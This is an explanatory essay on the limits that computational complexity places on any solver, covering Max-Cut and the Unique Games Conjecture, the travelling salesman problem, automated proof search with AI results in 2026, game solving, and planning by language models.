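Max-Cut is the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Assigning each node to a group by coin toss cuts half the links on average, and until the 1990s nobody could guarantee much more. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that cuts, on average, at least 0.878 times as many links as the best possible split.

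Let x_i be 1 if node i is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. The link between nodes i and j then contributes (1 − x_i·x_j)/2 to the cut, which is 1 if the nodes are in different groups and 0 otherwise. Maximizing the total is NP-hard when every x_i must be 1 or −1. Goemans and Williamson relaxed this restriction by replacing each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in n dimensions. If the angle between two arrows is θ, the link between their nodes contributes

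(1 − cos θ)/2.

Semidefinite programming finds the best arrangement of arrows to any desired precision in polynomial time. Every ordinary split corresponds to an arrangement in which all the arrows lie along one line, pointing forward or backward, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the best cut.

To turn the arrows back into a split, the method slices the space in two with a random flat surface through the arrows' common starting point. Nodes whose arrows lie on the same side go into the same group. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/180°, so the ratio of a link's chance of being cut to its relaxed contribution is

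(θ/180°) / ((1 − cos θ)/2).

This ratio is smallest at about 133.6°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878. On average, the split cuts at least 0.878 times the relaxed maximum, and therefore at least 0.878 times the best cut.

In a triangle, for example, the best split cuts two of the three links. The arrows settle at 120° to one another, and each link contributes 0.75, for a total of 2.25. Any slice puts two arrows on one side and one on the other, so the method finds the best split. Because the total is an upper limit, no split can cut all three links. For any network, the relaxation gives both a split and an upper limit on the number of links any split can cut. If the number of links cut is close to that limit, the split is nearly optimal, whatever the general ratio.

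Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman later found networks on which the relaxation overestimates the best split by as much as the ratio allows. The nodes are points on a high-dimensional sphere, with links between points about 134° apart. The best split cuts about 74% of the links, but the relaxed maximum is over 84%. This result limited only one technique, and a different method might have reached 0.9. Without further assumptions, theorists could prove only that guaranteeing a ratio above 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes.

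### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture about unique games that would settle many such questions. In a unique game, a solver gives each node of a network one of k labels. Each link has a rule that pairs each label at one end with exactly one label at the other, and no two labels share a partner. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives the formal definition, in which a labeling satisfies a link if its rule turns the label at one end into the label at the other. Max-Cut is a unique game with two labels, where satisfying a link means giving its two ends different labels.

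If some labeling satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly by choosing a label for one node and following the rules from link to link, trying at most k starting labels. But if even the best labeling breaks 1% of the rules, this method can fail, because following a broken rule gives a wrong label, which then leads to others. The Unique Games Conjecture is that, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labeling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from games where none satisfies more than δ. If both are 0.01, for example, the task is to distinguish games where at least 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from games where at most 1% can.

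Khot and Oded Regev showed that the conjecture would make 2 the best possible ratio for the camera problem. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that it would also make 0.878 the best possible ratio for Max-Cut. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that, if the conjecture is true, a standard semidefinite relaxation gives the best possible ratio for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible when each involves a fixed number of variables.

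Theorists disagreed about whether to believe the unique games conjecture. In 2010 Arora, Boaz Barak and Steurer found a method for solving unique games that is much faster than exponential, which made some theorists doubt the conjecture. Support for it came from the proof of a weaker conjecture, described in *On the Proof of the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture* (Khot, 2019). That proof implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games where some labeling satisfies half the rules from those where none satisfies more than a tiny fraction.

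On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof, by one of its models, of the full Unique Games Conjecture. The proof translates any 3-SAT formula into a unique game in polynomial time, with the required gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas (Xie 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). The Lean version has 475 files and includes a proof of the PCP theorem. The model reached the conjecture as a step in another task, on the limits of semidefinite programming.

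Proofs of this kind use a code to turn each label into a longer string, then test the string after introducing random errors. The errors must rarely change the label that a correct string represents, or solvable formulas would produce games with too many broken rules. They must also expose strings that represent no label. According to Xie, the model invented a code that meets both requirements, which let it reuse a theorem from the 2-to-2 proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists heard rumors of the proof in September and hurried to publish a result of their own. Their paper, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), concerns games whose rules are looser and can all be satisfied at once.

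OpenAI also released proofs of the main consequences that do not use unique games. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists direct proofs that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 0.878 for Max-Cut or less than a factor of two for the camera problem. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the direct proofs cover all constraint problems of Raghavendra's kind. None of these limits depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them.

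Another of the direct proofs concerns Min-UnCut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as few links as possible inside them. The best split is the same as for Max-Cut, but guaranteeing a result within any constant factor of the minimum is NP-hard. Suppose a network has 1,000 links and the best split cuts 990. A Max-Cut ratio of 0.878 by itself guarantees only 870 cut links, so 130 could remain uncut, which is 13 times the minimum of 10.

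### What a better solver could still gain

If P ≠ NP, a superintelligence can't improve on the general guarantee for Max-Cut that Goemans and Williamson gave in 1994, or on the constant ratio that a simple method achieves for the camera problem. But this limit applies only to methods that must work on every instance. For networks where no node has more than three links, for example, a known method guarantees about 0.93 of the maximum cut.

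The limits also have little bearing on instances of ordinary size. Xie notes that the exponent in the size of OpenAI's translation grows like a tower of powers as the permitted error shrinks. Even with an exponent of only 100, a formula with ten variables would become a game of roughly 10^100 rules. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast method that works on every unique game small enough to write down. The translation's size is also why the theorem is compatible with the fast method from 2010.

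### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. Theorists prove it NP-hard by translating into it one of Karp's 21 problems, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Each point becomes a city, with linked points 1 mile apart and unlinked points 1,000n miles apart. If the network has such a round trip, the shortest tour is n miles long. Otherwise, every tour is more than 1,000 times as long. A method that always found a tour at most 1,000 times the shortest length could tell these cases apart, so finding such a tour is also NP-hard. The same argument works for any other ratio. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) proves that the obstacle remains even if the solver starts with predictions with arbitrarily small error.

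With real distances, a direct trip is never longer than a detour. In 1976 Nicos Christofides used this to guarantee a tour at most 3/2 as long as the shortest. His method starts with the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities. This is no longer than the best tour, since removing one leg from a tour leaves the cities connected. The method then pairs up the cities that have an odd number of roads, keeping the total distance between partners as small as possible, and adds a road between each pair. If the best tour is shortened to visit only these cities, its alternate legs form two such pairings, and the shorter one is at most half the tour's length. Every city now has an even number of roads, so the salesman can drive each road once and return home. Skipping cities he has already visited turns this route into a tour without making it longer.

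In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved this very slightly. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) gives the best known ratio as 1.5 − 10^−34, and proves that guaranteeing anything below 111/110, about 1.009, is NP-hard. In *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the improvement to a postman who must walk certain streets, and they report a gain of more than 10^−36. The best possible ratio could be anywhere from 1.009 to just under 1.5, so a better thinker might still find a much better guarantee.

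Restricting the distances allows better guarantees. If the distance between two cities is the number of links between them in a network, Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel guarantee a ratio of 1.391 in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (2026). The previous record of 1.4 had stood for 14 years, and theorists conjecture that 4/3 is possible. For cities on a flat map, Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods in 1996 that produce tours as close to the shortest as one likes, but these methods are too slow to be useful at high precision.

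Practical software has no such guarantee but does far better. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the largest instance anyone has solved exactly, which came from a chip application at Bell Laboratories. The program Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006.

Concorde first solves a version of the traveling salesman problem in which a tour can use fractions of a road. It gives the road between each pair of cities a number from 0 to 1, requires the numbers at each city to add up to 2, and minimizes the total distance by linear programming. Every real tour meets these requirements, so no tour can be shorter than this minimum. The program then adds rules that all tours obey but the fractional solution breaks. For example, the numbers on the roads leaving any group of cities must add up to at least 2, which prevents separate loops. If the added rules raise the minimum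 to the length of a known tour, that tour is optimal. If new rules stop helping, the program picks a road and considers separately the tours that use it and those that don't. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues trace the method of adding rules in this way to 1954, when George Dantzig and two colleagues used it on 49 American cities.

The Waterloo group has since solved several instances based on real road maps. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives rough estimates of the computing time, in years on a single processor core:

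| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems searched | Processor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

The Korean instance has about 2 × 10^367308 possible tours, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. Solving it took less than a fifth of the computing time needed for the British pubs instance, partly because the group compared 16 ways of dividing a subproblem before choosing one. The group is unsure whether the new approach is generally better or just happened to work well on this instance.

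Finding a good tour takes much less time than proving that a tour is the shortest. An hour after receiving the Korean data, Keld Helsgaun had a tour only 0.09% longer than the shortest, a difference of under four hours in a walk of 178 days. He found the shortest tour the next day, but the proof took until March.

The shortest known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world is 7,515,756 kilometers long. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025, improving on the previous record by 44 meters. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* also gives a lower limit from 2007, which shows that the record tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. A superintelligence could therefore shorten it by at most 3,538 kilometers, and perhaps by much less, since the shortest possible tour may be longer than the lower limit. Proving such limits doesn't require a solver as elaborate as Concorde. Merz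 and Huhse (2008) described a faster method that proves its tours to be about 1% above the optimum on average, and considered it usable for ten million cities.

These successes depend on how the cities are arranged. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed layouts of only 200 cities that take the Concorde software several days to solve, more than a million times longer than ordinary instances of that size. Their cities also lie on a flat map, so ordinary geometry doesn't guarantee that an instance is easy for Concorde.

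### When the last percent matters

UPS said in the 2010s that cutting one mile a day from each driver's route would save it up to $50 million a year. If a route is 100 miles long, that mile is one percent. At the same rate, closing a gap of 0.09%, as Helsgaun did on his second day, would save up to $4.5 million a year. The proof that followed would have cost about $19,000 at five cents per processor-hour. It showed that further searching was pointless but didn't shorten the tour.

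A single driver's route has perhaps a hundred stops, few enough for Concorde to find the shortest tour in seconds. Traffic, wrong addresses and absent customers are likely to delay the driver more than any remaining flaw in the tour, so better forecasts would help more than better optimization. Planning a whole fleet is harder. When vans have limited space and customers choose delivery times, exact methods often fail at a few hundred customers, so a better heuristic could still save money.

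## Finding mathematical proofs

Mathematicians can't settle for approximate answers, because a single false step makes a proof invalid. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length. If huge search spaces limited every mind, we ought to see the effect in the progress of mathematics.

### Proofs of limited length

In a formal proof, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof quickly. Finding a proof is much harder. Church and Turing showed that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A program can try all strings of symbols in order of length until it finds a proof, but it will run forever if none exists.

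Limiting the length of a proof makes the search finite. The problem is whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, where n counts as the input size. This problem is in NP, with the proof as the evidence.

Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length is also NP-hard, because any 3-SAT formula can be translated into the statement "some assignment of true and false satisfies this formula". If such an assignment exists, writing it down and checking each condition gives a proof with a polynomial number of symbols. If none exists, the statement is false, and sound axioms can't prove it. Deciding whether the statement has a proof within that polynomial limit therefore decides whether the formula can be satisfied. Buss (1995) showed in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that the problem is NP-complete even in propositional logic, which has only words like "and",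 "or" and "not" and can't directly express "some assignment exists".

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

The logician Kurt Gödel asked about this problem 15 years before Cook's theorem, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, defined φ(n) as the number of steps the best possible machine needs, on the hardest statement, to determine whether a proof of n symbols exists. He asked how fast φ(n) grows. If it grew only like k·n or k·n², for some constant k, machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions "apart from formulating the axioms". A mathematician could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless.

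Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible. It would reduce the number of steps from N, the number of strings to try, to about log N or (log N)². He knew of similar reductions in other problems, such as testing whether a number is the remainder when some square is divided by a given prime. He also asked how quickly a machine could recognize primes, and mathematicians found a polynomial-time method in 2002. The only lower bound he could offer was φ(n) ≥ k·n, which Buss proved in 1995. According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (2014), Gödel's letter came to light around 1989 and can be seen as the first statement of P versus NP.

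In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss (2021) draws on experience to argue against Gödel's optimism. Buss reasons that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and that some of this difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. If so, no feasible method can answer all such questions reliably. The argument depends on how difficult mathematics really is, and in 2021 most of the evidence for that came from human mathematicians.

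### Dean and Naibo's argument

The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo reason in the opposite direction, from the complexity of the formal problem to the difficulty of mathematics. The argument of Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of the problem "does this statement follow from these axioms?" accurately measures how difficult that is.
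2. For a wide range of axioms and logical rules, this problem has high complexity.
3. If a problem has high complexity, deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult for any computer that people can build and use.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The evidence for premise 2 is strong. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether the usual axioms prove it. Weaker axioms can make the problem decidable but still very hard. For example, a program can settle any statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of each large enough length n, where c is a constant above zero. If c were 0.1 and 100 symbols were long enough for the theorem to apply, some statement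 of that length would take more than 2^1024 steps. On premise 3, Dean and Naibo note that a machine could escape some of these limits if it kept multiplying its processors, but nobody could build one that did so indefinitely.

The second half of premise 1 is much weaker, because it uses the difficulty of arbitrary statements to measure that of the ones mathematicians care about. Dean and Naibo recognize the problem. Mathematicians have long had an especially quick test for whether a number of the form 2^m − 1 is prime, and the other questions they choose to study might also be easier than most, or they might be harder. Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile case in which computers had resolved a longstanding open question, though they wrote that one would be "highly germane".

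They did examine three smaller successes:

- In the 1990s, William McCune's program proved that three simple equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The successful run took eight days.
- In 2016, a satisfiability solver showed that if the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are split into two groups, one group must contain numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². This is not true of the numbers from 1 to 7,824. The proof takes up 200 terabytes.
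- In work published in 2024, a language model repeatedly revised short programs, over about 2.5 million rounds, to find a large set of points with no three in a line on a certain eight-dimensional grid. It found 512 points, and the previous record was 496.

Dean and Naibo say all three results came from brute force, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. They add that each result can be stated as "there is an object with this property", which one example can prove. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many cases, so no single example can prove it. Dean and Naibo expect AI's influence on mathematics to remain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

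The distinction matters less than it seems, because a proof about infinitely many cases is itself a finite object that a computer can check. Searching for such a proof is therefore also a search for one example. Dean and Naibo accepted this but thought automated provers would struggle to find the analogies and new concepts that famous problems usually require.

### The record of 2026

Dean and Naibo's examples of important open questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Both have now been solved. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, equivalent to a century of work for a single agent. *Quantifying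 the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 while working with internal Claude models.

Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October took far less effort. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, which Fortnow cited as a reminder that AI isn't solving everything. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. It estimates that the average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

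These results don't fit Dean and Naibo's description of AI mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a search for a single object can produce. djbinder found a similar pattern among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, where counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

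A weaker version of Dean and Naibo's conclusion is still true. Mathematicians can always pose harder questions, and no program will ever settle them all. But AI could still make most of today's questions much easier to answer, which Dean and Naibo thought unlikely.

### How a search avoids most of the possibilities

An alphabet of 50 symbols allows 50^1000, or about 10^1699, strings of 1,000 symbols. Even if every token were a complete attempt at a proof, a search that generates 20 million tokens would try only about one in 10^1692 of these strings. Many proofs are far longer than 1,000 symbols, including a 199-page proof in the October release.

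Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but considering only legal steps still leaves far too many possibilities. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with 1,000 legal choices at each step and only one that works. If a solver picks the right choice with probability p each time, it needs about 1/p^100 attempts on average to get the whole proof right:

| Chance of picking the right step | Attempts needed |
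|---|---|
| 0.1% (a random guess) | 10^300 |
| 50% | 10^30 |
| 90% | 38,000 |
| 99% | 3 |

The time all four solvers need grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A solver that chooses each step correctly 90% of the time would need about 10^46 attempts to find a 1,000-step proof. But better judgment makes the 100-step proof easy to find, while no plausible increase in computing power would let the random guesser find it.

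Checking the steps separately helps even more. If the solver could confirm each step before going on to the next, even a 50% chance of getting each step right would mean only about two tries per step, or 200 in total. Mathematicians do something similar when they break a proof into lemmas, which are smaller results they can prove separately. But a lemma can be true and still not help prove the theorem. The agents that Maier described proved hundreds of lemmas about P versus NP with no sign of an answer.

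A solver can judge steps well partly because proofs of different theorems share parts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". A solver that has learned such tricks has far fewer steps to consider. The model also used unfamiliar ideas. Moshkovitz, quoted by Aaronson, called the code at the center of the Unique Games proof "alien".

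### Whether interesting theorems are easier

One explanation for these successes is that the theorems mathematicians care about are not worst cases. A conjecture usually becomes interesting because it is connected to other mathematics, and those connections suggest ways to prove it. The statements that make proof search hard in the worst case may lack such connections. *Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) points out that a theorem with a long proof may still be trivial or unimportant.

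Another explanation is selection. AI may have found only the proofs that were within reach, in which case its successes would be weak evidence about the problems that remain. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, expected a similar pattern. He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a difficult core that would "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge" (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

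The October release provides little evidence for choosing between these explanations, because it doesn't describe how the successes differ from the more than 3,600 failures. The count of 32 in 100 is better evidence, because the problems were chosen by how often papers mention them, not by whether AI could solve them, and they had also resisted many human attempts. A large share of important open problems must therefore have had proofs or disproofs much easier to find than the worst case allows.

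The failures are harder to interpret, because when a model finds no proof, there may be none, or only an enormous one, or a short one that the model missed. Gödel's machine would have distinguished the last case from the other two, because it could also determine that no proof of a given length exists. Current AI systems can't do that, so their success is not evidence that P = NP.

At least some failures to find a proof reflected the limits of the solver at the time. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results that took about $2,000 worth of tokens to find, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, the company had also tried the Millennium Prize problems without success. A month later, OpenAI solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, with a much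 larger search.

The Riemann hypothesis followed a similar course. It says that certain zeros of a function, which determine how the primes are spaced, all lie on the center line of a strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude these zeros only from narrowing slivers at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model then ruled out a quarter of the strip, and the full proof came six weeks later. Several Millennium problems, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture (a question about geometric shapes defined by equations), were still open in late November, which is weak evidence that they are out of reach.

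### Short statements with very long proofs

Some theorems are impossible for any mind to prove directly, because even their shortest proofs are too long to write down. Suppose a computer could always calculate, from a statement's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. By trying every string up to that limit, it could determine whether the statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed no computer can do for every statement. So if the axioms stay fixed, the longest of these shortest proofs grow faster than any function a computer can calculate as statements get longer. This would be true even if P = NP.

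Logicians can construct short statements that have only extremely long proofs. One example is "This statement has no proof in fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros and the proof must use the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic. If the statement were false, it would have such a proof, and the axioms would prove something false. So if the axioms are sound, the statement is true, and any proof of it needs at least a googolplex symbols. One such proof checks every shorter string in turn and shows that none of them proves the statement.

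Yet the argument in the previous paragraph took only a few sentences to show that the statement is true. It assumed that the axioms are sound, which can't be proved from the axioms. Gödel stated in 1936 that no computable function of the new proof's length limits how much a stronger system can shorten a proof. A superintelligence faced with an impossibly long proof might therefore look for better axioms, the one task that Gödel's letter left to mathematicians, but it would also need some reason to trust them.

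These examples are artificial, but the theorem about splitting the numbers up to 7,825 may be a natural example on a smaller scale. It can be stated in one sentence, but Marijn Heule, who helped prove it, and Oliver Kullmann conjecture that every proof of it is too long for a person to survey. They call such a theorem an "alien truth", a term Dean and Naibo cite. If some open problems are like this, better judgment would not shorten their proofs, although a superintelligence with enough computing power might still find them.

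## Playing games and planning actions

Most of the limits on satisfiability and approximation assume that P ≠ NP. For some board games, theorists have proved without any such assumption that perfect play takes exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess on an n × n board in 1981, in *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*, and John Robson proved it for Go in 1983. Both problems are EXPTIME-complete, so they lie outside P, and no superintelligence could play either game perfectly on every large board in a reasonable time.

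### Why an opponent makes a problem harder

A formula with the two conditions "x or y" and "not-x or not-y" is true only when exactly one of x and y is true, so a solver who sets both variables can easily satisfy it. If the solver sets only x, and an opponent who wants the formula to fail then sets y, the opponent wins by copying the solver's choice. If the opponent goes first, the solver wins by picking the opposite value.

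A satisfying assignment is short evidence that a 3-SAT formula has a solution, but showing that a player can force a win takes a strategy that answers everything the opponent might do. If the opponent makes 50 choices between two options, the strategy may need answers to 2^50 sequences, or about 10^15. A computer can still determine the winner with little memory by trying the sequences one at a time, so the formula game is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) translated it into Go positions, which showed that Go is at least as hard.

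On large boards, chess and Go can be harder still because a game can last for exponentially many moves, so even one sequence of moves can be too long to store in polynomial memory. A computer can instead list every position and work backward from the finished games. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The list is exponentially long, and the theorems of Fraenkel, Lichtenstein and Robson imply that every method needs exponential time.

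These proofs need very long games. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves on each side without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, games have polynomial length and the problem is in PSPACE, which nobody has proved different from P. Wolfe notes in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that Robson's result is for Japanese rules, which forbid a player to undo a capture immediately but allow longer cycles. Wolfe shows that even Go endgames, in which only small, separate fights remain, are PSPACE-hard.

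A game with many possible moves isn't necessarily hard. Fraenkel compares chess with nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Nim can offer more moves than chess, but it has an easy winning strategy, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and taking two stones from the heap of 3 fixes it. Chess on boards of every size provably can't have a strategy this quick, but the proof doesn't rule one out for the ordinary board.

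### Games that computers have solved

A game is weakly solved when someone knows the result of perfect play from the starting position and a practical strategy that achieves it. Three well-known examples are:

| Game | Year | Result of perfect play | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1988 | First player wins | 5 × 10^12 |
| Checkers | 2007 | Draw | 5 × 10^20 |
| Othello | 2023 | Draw | 10^28 |

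Hiroki Takizawa announced the Othello result in *Othello is Solved* (2023), though some dispute it. The checkers proof took 18 years and about 10^14 calculations, or one for every five million positions. The proof could skip most positions because showing that one side can at least draw requires only one good move for that side at each turn and every reply by its opponent.

Computers play chess perfectly only when seven or fewer pieces are left. The full game has very roughly 5 × 10^44 positions. If proving the result of perfect play required examining one in five million of them, a machine examining 10^18 positions a second would need about three trillion years. A cleverer proof might require examining a much smaller share, but no theorem establishes how small that share could be.

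### How programs choose strong moves

Chess programs don't need to solve the game to play it well. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a program that learned by playing against itself for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. For any position, its neural network gives each move a probability and estimates who is winning. The program then explores possible continuations, and at each position it follows the move with the highest value of

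Q + 1.5 · P · √N / (1 + m).

Q is the average result found so far after that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and m is the number of times the search has tried the move.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A, to which the network assigns a high probability (P = 0.6), 90 times with an average result of 0.10, and move B (P = 0.1) only 4 times with an average of 0.05. The formula gives A a score of about 0.20 and B 0.35, so the search tries B next. If B's average doesn't improve, its score falls as m grows, and the search returns to A after six more tries. If B proves strong, its Q rises and the search keeps exploring it. The program finally plays a move that the search has visited often. It has examined only a minute fraction of the possible games, and the move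 is not guaranteed to be the best.

### What more computing power buys

Braun measured the program's strength on the Elo scale, in which a lead of 476 points gave the chess program Komodo an expected score of 0.94 against Magnus Carlsen:

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Each doubling adds about 141 points between 100 and 1,000 searches, but only about 41 between 10,000 and 100,000. In the TalkChess forum thread *Doubling of time control*, members found a similar decline for another chess engine. The first doubling of that engine's speed added 144 points and the eighth added 51, which corresponds to an expected score of 57%. One member thought that both sides play more carefully when they have more time, so more games end in draws.

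Better evaluation of positions can improve play as much as several doublings of computation. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design, with about as many parameters as the old one, raised the chess engine Leela's rating by more than 100 points. In a similar test, the rival engine Stockfish gained about 46 points from 14 months of development.

Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, is the clearest example of how winning differs from playing perfectly. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the games, until play was nearly perfect. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins, so a player who draws twice as many wins two-thirds of the time.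 *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found that playing strength grows with computing power in the same way in Connect Four and Pentago.

The computing power needed for perfect play in Hex grew sevenfold with each step in board size. Jones's programs took just under three hours on one graphics card to master the 9 × 9 board. If the trend continued, a 14 × 14 board would take about six years and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years. But doubling a player's computing power gave the same advantage on every board Jones tested. On larger boards, perfect play may therefore be infeasible while a better player's lead over a worse one stays just as large.

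### Opponents who make mistakes

More search can make a chess program worse at beating people if the search assumes perfect replies. When Leela starts a game without its queen, searching more than about 800 positions per move makes it weaker against humans, according to *Search-contempt* (2025). Every move loses against a perfect opponent, so a deep search gives little reason to prefer moves that people find hard to answer. A search method that assumes a weaker opponent raised the ratings of Leela's handicap versions by 150 points against people online.

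A large enough head start can outweigh better play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap in each game. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the handicap was worth 18.5 points and gave Shin a 99% chance of winning. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. He avoided fights and protected his lead. People who start far enough ahead of a superintelligence might also be able to keep their lead by avoiding complicated situations, although KataGo did win one game despite the handicap.

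A program that plays well can also have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the new program. It let KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed this weakness. A guarantee that no such weakness exists would have to cover every possible opponent, and the hardness theorems for games are about this kind of guarantee.

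### Planning without an opponent

In classical planning, the planner knows the starting situation and the exact effect of every action, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved this problem PSPACE-complete. It is hard even without an opponent because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs takes more than a billion moves. If the plan has to be short, the problem is in NP, and some planners translate it into 3-SAT for a satisfiability solver.

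Until recently, language models were poor planners. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports a 63% success rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking. The model's plans ran for an average of about 20 actions before breaking a rule, on tasks that a classical planner solved in about 40 actions on average.

Newer models have caught up with specialized software. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks of eight kinds and checked every plan with a separate program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks (68%), GPT-5 solved 205 (57%), and the best classical planner solved 234 (65%). GPT-3.5 had solved none. One of GPT-5's plans, for an elevator carrying passengers, had 1,729 steps. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with random letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231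 tasks, but GPT-5 solved only 152.

The language models did best where a simple routine works at any size. Some tasks involved rearranging up to 477 stacked blocks, and Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This moves no block more than twice, so the plan is long but easy to find. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners are still far better at it. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete and has no such routine. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and the best planner solved 22.

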